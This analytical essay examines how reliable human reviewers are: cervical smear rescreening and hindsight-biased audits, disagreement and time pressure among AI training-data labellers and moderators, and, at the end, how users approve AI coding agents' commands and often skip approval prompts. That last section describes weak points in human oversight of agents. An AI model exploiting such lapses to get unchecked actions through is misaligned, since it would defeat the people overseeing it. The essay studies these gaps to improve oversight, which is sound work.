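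One reason is that a new reading often makes no difference to the patient. Women with the two most dangerous types, HPV 16 and 18, should have a colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix, whatever their smear shows. The second readers were also not very good at identifying the women who needed treatment. Among women whose HPV type was known, they flagged about 28% of those whose biopsy showed a high-grade lesion or cancer (75 of 266) and about 18% of the others. Some slides from women with serious lesions may have contained no abnormal cells. But the second readers presumably knew that these women had HPV, which may have made them more likely to call a doubtful cell abnormal.

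### Does rescreening make people more careful?

Rescreening could still be worthwhile if expecting a check makes people read more carefully. HHS hoped for this effect when it wrote the rules. Utagawa and colleagues write that the 10% review "is supposed" to keep cytotechnologists attentive during monotonous work, but they didn't measure whether it does.

Routine rescreening is a weak deterrent to carelessness. If 10% of slides are rescreened and the second reader catches 27% of the misses among them, any particular miss has a 2.7% chance of being found. Suppose someone reads 12,000 slides a year, of which 5% are abnormal. At 80% sensitivity, they miss 120 abnormal slides, and rescreening finds about three. If they become careless and their sensitivity drops to 70%, rescreening finds about five. A supervisor could not distinguish that increase from chance. A quick reader who caught 60% of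 all the misses would find 72 at 80% sensitivity and 108 at 70%.

People may not know these odds, and some would probably take more care because a colleague might look at their work. But expecting a check can also make people less careful. The three cytotechnologists in the Indianapolis speed experiment cut corners even though they knew about the rereading. They were under unusual pressure, so this is only weak evidence about ordinary work.

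The rise in sensitivity at McGill from 85% to 88% is not good evidence of deterrence either. The group grew from 11 readers to 15 between the two periods, and the study had no comparison group without prescreening. Practice and feedback could also have improved the readers' performance.

A laboratory could test deterrence by telling randomly chosen readers that colleagues will recheck half of their negatives next month instead of a tenth. It would then compare the two groups' sensitivity using rapid prescreening, because the rechecks would find too few misses to show a difference.

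## What does re-reading old slides after a cancer show, and why should it be blind?

Rereading the old slides of women who later developed cancer finds far more misses than rereading a random sample. But reviewers who know about the cancer may be quicker to call a cell abnormal. Even a perfect review of these slides can't show how often a laboratory misses lesions in its everyday work.

When a patient is diagnosed with a new advanced lesion or cancer, US laboratories must reread her negative smears from the previous five years. In England, the clinician who treats a woman for cervical cancer reports the case to a hospital coordinator, who organises a review of her slides. The NHS Cervical Screening Programme's *NHS CSP Audit of Invasive Cervical Cancer* (2012) describes an early version of the rules, under which reviewers reread everything from the ten years before the diagnosis. The main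 purpose was to educate staff.

The CDC lists two laboratories that reread both ordinary negatives and slides from the five years before an advanced lesion or cancer. The table gives the share of each group in which reviewers found a miss.

| Laboratory | Ordinary negatives | Negatives before an advanced lesion or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| University teaching hospital | 0.28% | 25.8% |
| State laboratory | 0.7% | 13.6% |

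The yield was about 90 times as high at the hospital and 19 times as high at the state laboratory. The hospital figure is rough, because its ordinary sample included some high-risk women and the CDC's table doesn't show what counted as a miss in that sample. Results elsewhere ranged from 15% of 80 slides to 94% of 17.

Random samples do so much worse because very few negative slides come before a cancer. In Poland's screening programme, 2.1 in 10,000 negative slides were followed by a cancer diagnosis within 42 months (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023, *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*).

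Gajjar, Ahmadzai and colleagues (2014), in *Histology Verification Demonstrates That Biospectroscopy Analysis of Cervical Cytology Identifies Underlying Disease*, report an early English result that caused some alarm about cytology. Reviewers re-read 3,759 slides that laboratories had passed as normal in women who later had cervical cancer, and judged only 45% to be normal. Of the rest, 11% were inadequate samples, 21% showed low-grade changes and 23% showed high-grade changes, as percentages of all the slides. Later figures from the NHS Cervical Screening Programme cover 19,140 such slides up to March 2019. Reviewers agreed that 52% were normal, and put 24% in the high-grade, glandular or possible cancer categories. They judged 39% normal among slides from the last two years before diagnosis, when a lesion is more likely to have been present.

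### Why the yield is not an error rate

These reviews leave out the millions of negative slides from women who stayed healthy, and also the women with missed lesions that a later smear caught or that went away untreated. They therefore don't show that English laboratories misread nearly half of their slides.

The share of slides whose results reviewers change is a poor measure even for comparing laboratories. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory reads 100,000 slides, 5,000 of them abnormal, and that the reviewers make no mistakes. Of the women whose abnormal slides the laboratory misses, 3% soon develop cancer. Another 20 women develop cancer although their slides contained no abnormal cells, because the sample missed the lesion or the cancer grew quickly.

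| Sensitivity | Abnormal slides missed | Cancers after a missed slide | Cancers after a truly normal slide | Share abnormal on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| 80% | 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 60% | 2,000 | 60 | 20 | 75% |

The worst laboratory misses four times as many slides as the best, but its share on review is less than twice as high. The share can even rise while the number of misses falls. In England, reviewers called 295 negative slides from the two years before diagnosis abnormal in the 2013–16 audit and 267 in the 2016–19 audit. As a share of the slides they reviewed, that was a rise from 61% to 64%. (The later audit is less complete, so the fall in numbers may be partly an artefact.)

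The number of truly normal slides also depends on how well doctors and nurses take the samples. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* cites one study that attributed 81% of the negative smears before a cancer to poor sampling. In a Polish audit, all three experts judged the sample inadequate for only 3 of 48 smears.

### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee once you know it happened. A reviewer who knows that a woman developed cancer will search her slide harder and give more weight to a doubtful cell.

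Some of this is sound reasoning, because a doubtful smudge is more likely to mean disease on a cancer patient's old slide than on a routine slide. So the reviewer may be right that the smudge was a sign of disease but wrong to blame the first reader for passing it.

The UK government's *Reviewing historic SurePath slides*, which is guidance for England on one type of slide, requires reports to women to include a caveat that the reviewers worked "in the full knowledge that it is a case of cervical cancer." *Cervical audit cases* (2025), a presentation from the British professional body BAC, suggests asking whether a competent person would see the abnormal cells every time. That is the right question, but a reviewer who already knows the woman developed cancer is badly placed to answer it.

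Blinding a review properly requires three things:

- The reviewer must not know what happened to the patient.
- The reviewer must not know the first verdict, so someone has to remove any ink marks and paperwork that reveal it.
- The pile must include control slides from women who did not develop cancer, preferably from the same laboratory and period, so that the stain or the age of the glass doesn't give them away.

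Without control slides, hiding the names and diagnoses achieves little, because reviewers can guess why they have been given the slides. Controls also show how often reviewers call ordinary slides abnormal. But recreating normal working conditions would take many controls. With two controls per case, a third of the slides come from women with cancer, and bringing that down to 1% would take 99 controls per case.

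### A blind audit in Poland

Macios and colleagues identified 613 negative smears from 2010 to 2013 that came before a cancer. For each one, they randomly chose two other slides from the same laboratory as controls. Some laboratories had destroyed their slides and one refused to send any, which left 374 case slides and 866 controls. Three pathologists, each with more than 30 years of experience, read all of the slides independently. They knew the purpose of the study but not the mix of slides. At least two had to agree on a verdict.

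| Verdict | Negatives before a cancer (374) | Control slides first read as negative (830) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 54.6% | 23.9% |
| of which agreed high-grade | 42.5% | 12.3% |
| Normal | 24.3% | 55.9% |
| Inadequate sample | 12.6% | 13.9% |
| No majority | 8.6% | 6.4% |

Macios and colleagues conclude that misreading was the main reason for the negative results, but the control slides make that conclusion less secure. The laboratories flagged only 2.6% of smears, so if 24% of all Polish negatives really were abnormal, they would have been catching only about a tenth of abnormal slides. It is much more likely that the pathologists were calling too many slides abnormal, and Macios and colleagues suggest that the pathologists may have expected to find many errors.

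The control slides allow a rough correction. If almost all of them were really normal, and the pathologists raised false alarms equally often on the case slides, the share of case slides that were truly abnormal was:

(54.6 − 23.9) ÷ (100 − 23.9) ≈ 40%

That is still a large share, and the gap between the two groups is far too wide to be due to chance, but an audit without controls would have reported 55%.

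The pathologists also disagreed a great deal. Their agreement was 0.27 for the case slides and 0.14 for the controls, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For the next audit, the programme chose experts by testing them on a standard set of slides rather than by reputation.

In a smaller study, *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives*, reviewers confirmed all 122 negative smears from women without cervical disease, but found abnormalities in 16 of 61 from women who later had cancer. Its controls were much cleaner than those in the Polish study, so it is stronger evidence of real misses, provided that the reviewers could not tell the two groups apart.

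In their Polish study, Macios and colleagues expected their blind audit to reclassify fewer slides than open audits had, but it reclassified more. Open audits in the UK had reclassified 37% to 46% of negatives as abnormal. This comparison can't show how much difference blinding makes, because the slides, laboratories and reviewers were all different. A fair test would have comparable reviewers read the same slides both blind and open. European guidelines recommend both kinds of reading, but the Polish study reports only blind ones.

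### Ireland's CervicalCheck review

In 2018 it emerged that at least 221 Irish women with cervical cancer had not been told about reviews that concluded their old smears should have led to different action. The government ordered an independent review, led by the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. According to The Journal, the review covered 1,659 slides from 1,038 women. UK laboratories reread the slides, and the reviewers knew the women had cancer.

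The reviewers reached a different result for 308 (30%) of the 1,034 women confirmed to have developed cancer (Medical Independent, 2019). Those women include some whose smears the programme had originally called abnormal. Among 196 women whose original result was negative, the reviewers changed the result for 88 (45%), according to Macios and colleagues.

The Journal (2019) reported that the panel considered the original result to have harmed the outcome for 159 women. The panel was judging whether opportunities to prevent cancer or find it sooner had been missed. The review did not determine whether anyone had read a slide negligently, according to The Irish Times' *Independent CervicalCheck report will not end controversy*.

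The health minister said the review had found that the programme was working effectively, according to the Irish Department of Health's *Minister for Health publishes Report of the Independent Expert Panel Review*. RTÉ News reported that one reason for confidence was that the pattern of changed results resembled the English programme's. This comparison is more informative than the 30% alone, because hindsight would have inflated both sets of results. But it can't rule out a moderate difference in quality, because the share of changed slides depends only weakly on the number of misses.

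### Four readers in Northern Ireland

The Northern Irish review began with doubts about the readers. In 2023 a report by the consulting arm of the Royal College of Pathologists found that several readers at the Southern Health and Social Care Trust's laboratory had fallen short of national standards for years. According to the report, the laboratory had probably missed abnormalities in significant numbers of women.

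The trust then reviewed the negative results of 17,425 women whose slides were first read by one of four of these people. Laboratories in three other trusts reread the slides, and some women had a new smear. The Southern Health and Social Care Trust's *Cervical Cytology Review* (2024) reports outcomes for 16,346 women. The result did not change for 96% of the women whose slides were reread. The trust invited 64 women for further assessment, and 11 needed treatment for precancerous changes or other significant findings.

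The review found no cancers, but it had excluded women already diagnosed with cancer. The trust counted 12 women with cancer whose last smear was read by one of the four, and separate audits raised concerns about the original result in eight of those cases. So the same four people can look much better or worse depending on which women a review includes.

Outside experts thought the review suggested that the original readings were of a high standard, according to *The Publication of Three Cervical Screening Related Reports*, a statement by Northern Ireland's health minister (Nesbitt, 2025). I would put less weight on the 96%.

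Armagh I reported an interim count that included around 300 low-grade abnormalities, or about 1.7% of the women, while most of the random samples in the CDC's table yielded less than 1%. The reviewers may have been stricter because they knew the four readers were under suspicion. The experts acknowledged that they had no comparable data from other laboratories, but mixing in slides from the laboratory's other readers would have provided a comparison.

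The evidence against the four readers was also flawed, as Atherton (2026), in *Summary Report on Issues Related to Northern Ireland Cervical Screening Programme (NICSP)*, explains. UK laboratories normally give negative slides a rapid review, but this one gave them a second full reading. A more thorough check finds more misses, which makes the first reader look worse. In the 10,000-slide example from the previous section, the first reader catches 400 abnormal slides and misses 100. Rapid review finds 17 of the misses, and full rereading of every negative finds 27:

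apparent sensitivity with rapid review = 400 ÷ 417 ≈ 96%

apparent sensitivity with full rereading = 400 ÷ 427 ≈ 94%

The true figure is 80% in both cases. Atherton also found that officials, laboratories and even the English guidance were inconsistent about how to calculate sensitivity. He concluded that nobody can say whether these problems explain all of the apparent underperformance.

A separate review of 12 women with cancer found that a few staff accounted for a disproportionate share of the false negatives, but they had read up to three times as many cases as their colleagues, according to Nesbitt. Someone who reads three times as many slides will miss three times as many lesions at the same sensitivity. The staff's heavy overtime may also have made them less accurate, but we can't tell from a count of misses without knowing how many slides each person read.

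Atherton argues that no one can attribute any particular missed cancer to a reader's underperformance, because good readers miss lesions too. Suppose competent readers catch 80 of 100 abnormal slides and a weak one catches 70. Ten of the weak reader's 30 misses, or a third, are due to underperformance, but no one can tell which ten. In Northern Ireland even that fraction is unknown, because the sensitivity figures are unreliable.

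### Weak readers and recurring misses

Triggered review can raise suspicion about a reader, but cancers alone provide few cases. At the Polish rate, someone who reads 12,000 smears a year would pass as normal two or three from women who soon develop cancer, and reviewers would call one or two of those abnormal. The US rule provides more cases because it also includes advanced precancerous lesions. A cluster of misses is a good reason to reread a larger sample of that reader's slides, blind and mixed with colleagues' work.

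Pooling cases from many laboratories can reveal the kinds of lesion that readers tend to miss, such as adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the gland cells that often starts high in the cervical canal. The NHS Cervical Screening Programme (2023) reports that reviewers saw possible glandular disease in 6.9% of the slides first read as negative, and in 12% of those from the two years before diagnosis. In the smaller study with 122 controls, reviewers changed the result for 52% of the negative slides that came before glandular tumours and 16% of those that came before squamous tumours, which are more common.

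Training could help if readers overlook glandular cells, but not if the cells never reached the slide. Macios and colleagues emphasise that these cells are hard to sample, but their figures give that explanation little support, because the pathologists confirmed similar shares of the negative slides as normal, 27% of those before adenocarcinoma and 24% of those before squamous cancer.

Such data can also point to problems with how laboratories organise their work. *Risk factors of cervical cancer after a negative cytological diagnosis* (Macios, Didkowska and colleagues, 2021) reported that 399 of 1,460 invasive cancers followed a normal smear. The odds of a normal result before a cancer were 60% higher in laboratories that read fewer than 9,000 of the programme's slides a year. The researchers tried many cut-offs and chose the one that fitted best, which probably exaggerates the effect. Still,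 misses may result from too little practice as well as from too much work.

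## How reliable are people who label AI training data or moderate content under quotas?

Two experts who compare the same pair of AI-written reports prefer the same one about 70% of the time. Labellers and moderators often work under time pressure, and many of them say it makes them less accurate, but a study that timed every label found no link between speed and agreement. There is no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm the right answer, so most of the evidence is about whether people agree, and people can agree on a wrong answer.

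### The task, the pay and the clock

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 comparisons of chatbot answers from over 6,400 people. Each person read a conversation and two possible replies, then chose one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or reported that neither was valid. They justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. They could look up facts online but not use a chatbot. The conversation and the two replies average about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, not including time spent checking anything.

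According to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), hundreds of OpenAI contractors do similar work on real ChatGPT conversations. They read a user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise a set of answers.

Pay varies widely. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid one cent per comparison, so a worker would have to make one every 2.4 seconds to earn $15 an hour. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered experts $250 an hour. The median rate advertised on a commercial job board, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, was $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, but adverts don't show what people take home. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by a union and an advocacy group, AWU-CWA and TechEquity, found median pay of $15 an hour. Two-thirds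 of them spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% earned anything for that time. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that workers in Kenya who helped make ChatGPT less toxic earned under $2 an hour.

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, by the sociologist Casilli (2025), reprints a Guardian article for which the newspaper interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google. One rater had 30 minutes per task when she started. Six months later, she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Another was told at first that quality mattered more than quantity, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

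In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of workers had an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Some said they lost pay if they ran over. A third of the workers with such targets skipped tasks or passed them on every week because of the time allowed. The survey recruited people through social media and workers' networks, so it probably attracted those with complaints. But the time limits are clearly maximums, whereas the federal rule for Pap smears sets a minimum average time per slide.

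### How often labellers agree

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts with at least a master's degree compared long research reports by AI systems. At least three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all the experts who judged a pair agreed 57.8% of the time.

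Two people who flipped coins would agree half the time, so researchers usually correct for chance with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For these experts, that gives (0.714 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.43. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, treats values above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong. But the experts would have agreed more on easier pairs. Lv and colleagues had kept only the two best reports on each question, because comparing a good report with a bad one adds little to a model's training.

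Agreement also gives a rough idea of how many labels might be wrong. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each expert independently misses it with probability *e*. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.714, so *e* ≈ 0.17

That would be about one wrong label in six, though many pairs probably have no single right answer.

Reliability depends as much on the question as on the people answering it. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged the same emotional-support replies on several criteria. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed what the user felt or thought. Because the sample was small, the true value for that second criterion could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments, and pairs of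 them agreed only 56% of the time, even though all had passed two attention checks.

Unclear instructions cause some of the disagreement. When *Multimodal RewardBench* gave its three experts better instructions, all three agreed on whether an answer was correct 75% of the time, up from 61%, without having to work more slowly.

Some published figures are much higher than these. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones, but it measures agreement in their cleaned dataset, not among everyone who labelled it. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team kept the three closest verdicts and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. With five labellers and only two possible answers, at least three always agree, so even five people flipping coins would show perfect agreement after this selection. The effect is smaller here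 because NVIDIA's scale has six verdicts and some pairs had only three labellers.

People don't always agree with themselves either. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that labellers who were asked some questions twice repeated their own answer 82% of the time. In the study of personal chatbots described earlier, people who came back after three days repeated only 68% of their choices. A second labeller is unlikely to agree with the first more often than the first agrees with herself.

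Comparisons with a blind expert come closest to measuring accuracy. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labelled TikTok content for hate speech. An expert then relabelled 120 of the items without seeing the workers' answers, and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them and on 96.3% of those where the workers had been unanimous. Individual workers agreed with each other much less (a kappa of 0.47), and on the most contested topics, pairs of workers gave the same label only 56% to 69% of the time. A majority vote can therefore be fairly reliable even when individual workers are not, although this evidence comes from one expert and 120 items.

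High agreement among labelers does not guarantee good labels, however. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert compared labels from people and AI models without knowing which were which. Overall, the expert preferred each about equally often. But for several labels on which the people agreed well with each other, the expert sided with the models more often.

Agreement among labellers was in a similar range in the first years of this kind of training. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 76% among OpenAI's early labellers and 63% among Anthropic's.

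### Do labellers get worse with time or speed?

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied the quality of labels on tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Three native-speaking students labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to tell, and the software recorded the time of every label.

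Agreement fell over the seven batches, from a kappa of 0.92 in the first to 0.60 in the last. Two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. They also sped up, from about 20 seconds a tweet in training to under nine. But they gained most of that speed by the second batch, when agreement was still high, and agreement fell most steeply in the fifth, when their pace had levelled off. They spent no longer on tweets where all three agreed than on tweets where they split.

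There is slightly more evidence for tiredness. The students' average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that two of the three students were labeling mechanically. The evidence is weak, because the mix of labels in the finished dataset would produce an average run of about 1.6 even if the tweets came in random order and everyone paid full attention.

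The strongest pattern was that the students agreed more when they labelled a tweet at nearly the same time. Their kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within the same minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that university deadlines spread the later work over more days and that the students' standards drifted apart. But a quarter of the tweets got all three labels within a minute, which would rarely happen if the students worked separately. Students working separately would also be unlikely to agree almost perfectly on tweets whose irony makes them hard to classify. The paper describes the students as working independently, yet the simplest explanation is that they sometimes sat together and conferred. In that case, the early scores were too high, and the later ones reflect the students' real level of agreement.

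This study therefore provides little evidence about whether a workload limit would help, and a nine-second judgement about a tweet is weak evidence of how well people compare two long answers. Abdulmumin and colleagues cite earlier research in which crowd workers did get worse over long sessions. They also note that creators of datasets like theirs usually publish a single agreement figure for the whole project, which hides any change during it. Their own overall kappa is 0.76, which counts as "excellent" by a common convention.

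### What wrong labels do to training

Suppose that a share *p* of careful labellers would prefer answer A, and that a share *e* of labels comes out backwards at random because someone slipped or stopped paying attention. Answer A then gets the correct labels of people who prefer it and the reversed labels of people who prefer B:

apparent preference = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = (1 − 2*e*)*p* + *e*

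If 90% truly prefer A and a fifth of the labels are reversed, A appears to win 74% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74).

| Share of labels reversed | A true 90% appears as | A true 60% appears as | Labels needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 60% | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 58% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 56% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 66% | 54% | 6.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

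Random errors make every preference look weaker, but as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed, the better answer is still chosen more often on average. The developer can compensate by collecting more labels. The last column shows how many times as many are needed to detect a slight preference with the same confidence, which is 1 ÷ (1 − 2*e*)² for an error rate of *e*. At the 17% error rate that the experts' agreement might imply, the developer would need about 2.3 times as many.

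More labels don't help if the errors lean one way. Imagine that answer A is short and correct, while answer B is long, confident and wrong. Of the labellers who check the facts, 90% choose A. But the timer leaves 60% of labellers no time to check, and nine in ten of those pick the longer answer. Then A gets:

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%

With 1,000 labels, the developer would be almost certain that people prefer the wrong answer, and would train the chatbot to write more like B. These numbers are invented, and hurried labellers may not have this exact preference. But a time limit that pushes all labellers towards the same shortcut changes what the model learns, whereas one that causes random slips costs money.

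Real labels do seem to contain errors of the second kind. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for labellers who answered inconsistently in two public datasets. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's harmful-or-not verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of those verdicts were presumably close votes that any change in the panel might have tipped. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency leaned systematically in a particular direction, so it would not average out.

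They argue that people often have no settled opinion on the question and make one up when asked, so tiredness is not their main explanation. A rested labeller with plenty of time could do the same. Removing inconsistent people can also skew the data. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested several filters, including one that drops the labellers who agree least with the others, and found that such filtering distorts the spread of opinion. A filter of that kind can remove careful labellers with unusual views along with careless ones.

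Google told the Guardian that raters' scores help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, hurried ratings would mislead Google about the quality of its products but would not directly change them.

### Moderating posts and chatbot output

Some of the same people also decide what users should see. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas, took a job as a "writing analyst" that turned out to be rating Google's Gemini chatbot. She told the Guardian, in the article that Casilli reprints, that her work eventually consisted entirely of flagging violent and sexually explicit output. She handled dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each.

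A worker at Telus, another contractor, described a tighter limit to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. The worker had five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video ran for three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. A three-hour video is 36 times as long as the limit, so the reviewer has to guess which parts to watch. By contrast, when a cytotechnologist looks at 22 of about 120 fields on a slide, a machine chooses which ones.

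The survey also includes a GlobalLogic worker whose employer expected 97% accuracy based on written guidelines that did not cover many of the responses raters saw. If fewer than 3% of items break the rules, a moderator can meet that target by passing everything without looking. If accuracy means matching someone else's verdict, the target can also be impossible to meet honestly, since a blind expert matched the majority on TikTok hate speech only 88% of the time.

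The rules that raters apply also change. In April 2025, GlobalLogic gave raters new guidelines that allowed a chatbot to repeat hate speech or sexually explicit material if the user had written it first. Sawyer said that some responses that were unacceptable a year earlier were now "perfectly permissible". Google said that its policies on hate speech had not changed. Anyone who rechecks old decisions has to apply the guidelines that were in force at the time, or some of the first reviewer's correct decisions will look like mistakes.

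Many errors probably come from a lack of training or expertise rather than from pace. Only 13% of the workers in the survey said they had been adequately trained for every task they received. Until late 2024, Google's contractors could skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. Google then told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note instead. One rater had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and another had to check answers in astrophysics. Giving them twice as long might help them look things up, but it would not give them expertise in oncology or physics.

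### Limits to protect the reviewer

A limit on disturbing material would be worth having to protect reviewers, even if seeing it all day didn't cause them to make more mistakes. Most of the evidence of harm comes from workers' own reports. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that videos of people dying and of cats being tortured had taken "a huge toll" on their mental health. Others described losing friends, having to stop work, or having old trauma return. These accounts are good evidence that the work harms some people, but the survey had no comparison group or clinical measurements, so it can't show how many are harmed or how the harm grows with each extra hour.

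Time pressure can contribute to the harm reviewers suffer. Sawyer had anxiety and panic attacks, which the Guardian attributes to the pressure of finishing dozens of tasks a day in ten minutes each. The content was also distressing, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The workers surveyed had little protection. Their employers had asked 70% of them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 11% said they would lose their jobs if they refused. Most (62%) had no mental health support from their employer. Only 1%, or one or two of the 160 people surveyed, had a cap on the time they could spend on sensitive content. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at the contractor Accenture, suggested that nobody should stay in such a role for more than six months to a year.

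A limit meant to protect accuracy should depend on how long items take to judge properly, while a limit on exposure should depend on how much disturbing material a person sees. A hundred harmless posts should hardly count towards the exposure limit. The two aims can conflict, because having a second person check a video of a killing makes the decision more reliable but requires two people to watch it. Blind rescreening adds to this exposure because the flagged items it mixes back in are the disturbing ones.

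### What the usual checks can detect

Companies often test labellers with questions whose answers they already know. One Telus worker said the company used such questions to rate people every week. Like the planted mammograms and slides described earlier, these questions can show that someone misses clear errors. They are less useful for assessing work on hard cases, because a fair test question needs an answer that nobody would dispute.

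A weekly test is also too short to enforce a target of 97%. If it has 20 questions, someone whose true accuracy is 97% will get at least one wrong in 46% of weeks, and a single mistake lowers the score to 95%. Someone whose true accuracy is 90% will get all 20 right in about one week in eight. The company would need to combine several months of results to tell these two people apart, but penalties may come quickly. In the survey, 31% of workers had been suspended at some point.

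The answers used to grade labellers are sometimes wrong, or at least debatable. A former worker at Outlier, a labelling platform, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company treated subjective projects as objective. The worker was a business expert, but a reviewer who was not had marked down their answers. Managers discouraged appeals and advised people to raise their average by completing more tasks. In such a system, labellers do best by predicting the reviewer's judgment.

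When OpenAI trained an early model to follow instructions in 2022, its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), and they tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Given that aim, the researchers' opinion is the right answer by definition. The agreement test is therefore a good check on whether labellers follow the researchers, but it can't reveal a mistake that the researchers share.

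Collecting several labels for each item doesn't require an answer key. If each labeller is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and the majority of five 5.8%. NVIDIA collects three to five independent verdicts on every item, which is a far more thorough check than the second reading of a tenth of negative Pap smears. The method is weaker when labellers make the same errors. If three labellers all lack the time to check a fact, their majority vote is little more reliable than one labeller's answer.

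Chatbots are a new source of shared errors. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT's answers lost their jobs for using AI tools to do it, and that agencies managing upwards of 10,000 contractors audit their staff for such shortcuts. Three people who paste the same question into the same chatbot will agree closely, so measures of agreement would make their work look reliable. Giving them the same item twice might not expose them, since the chatbot may well give the same answer again. A test question would expose them only if the chatbot gets it wrong.

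Review by colleagues is often not blind. At GlobalLogic, a second rater gets the same case, and if the two disagree, they hold a "consensus meeting". One worker told the Guardian that "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". The Guardian reports that researchers think such collaboration can improve accuracy, but it also quotes Casilli, who warned that people with "stronger cultural capital" or greater motivation may sway the group. A meeting can help if one rater noticed an invented fact that the other missed, but agreement reached this way is useless as a measure of quality. The company can see how often its raters disagree, and about what, only if it keeps their ratings from before the meeting.

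## Do people who approve AI agents' work check less as they approve more?

People probably do check less as they approve more, but long runs of approvals explain only part of what they miss. In an Anthropic test, 1,053 paid software testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Most testers therefore approved the dangerous command even when they had just started. Records of code review also show people approving more of AI agents' work as they gain experience, but this could be because they are checking less or because the work is getting better.

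### Prompts and code reviews

An approval prompt pauses a coding agent and shows the user its next action. In manual mode, which was the default for all users until August 2026, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind. The user may learn very little from the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

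A code review happens after the agent has written code and submitted it as a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a project's code. The reviewer reads the changed lines, can comment on particular lines (inline comments), and then approves the changes, asks for different ones, or only comments.

Prompts are far more frequent than code reviews. Anthropic reports that prompts require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day from a developer, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Someone who answers 100 prompts in four hours gets one every 2.4 minutes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed agents' code at least ten times. They averaged 29 reviews over about seven months, or roughly one a week.

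### How often people approve, or stop being asked

In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts. In August 2026, it reported 97%. The figures may come from different users or ways of counting, so they are weak evidence of a rise.

Many users skip some or all approval prompts. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users let the agent run without any prompts in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. By June, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

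Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's February post. They may be watching the agent as it works instead of approving each step, though an interruption can come too late. But they may also give it longer and harder tasks, which provide more reasons to interrupt.

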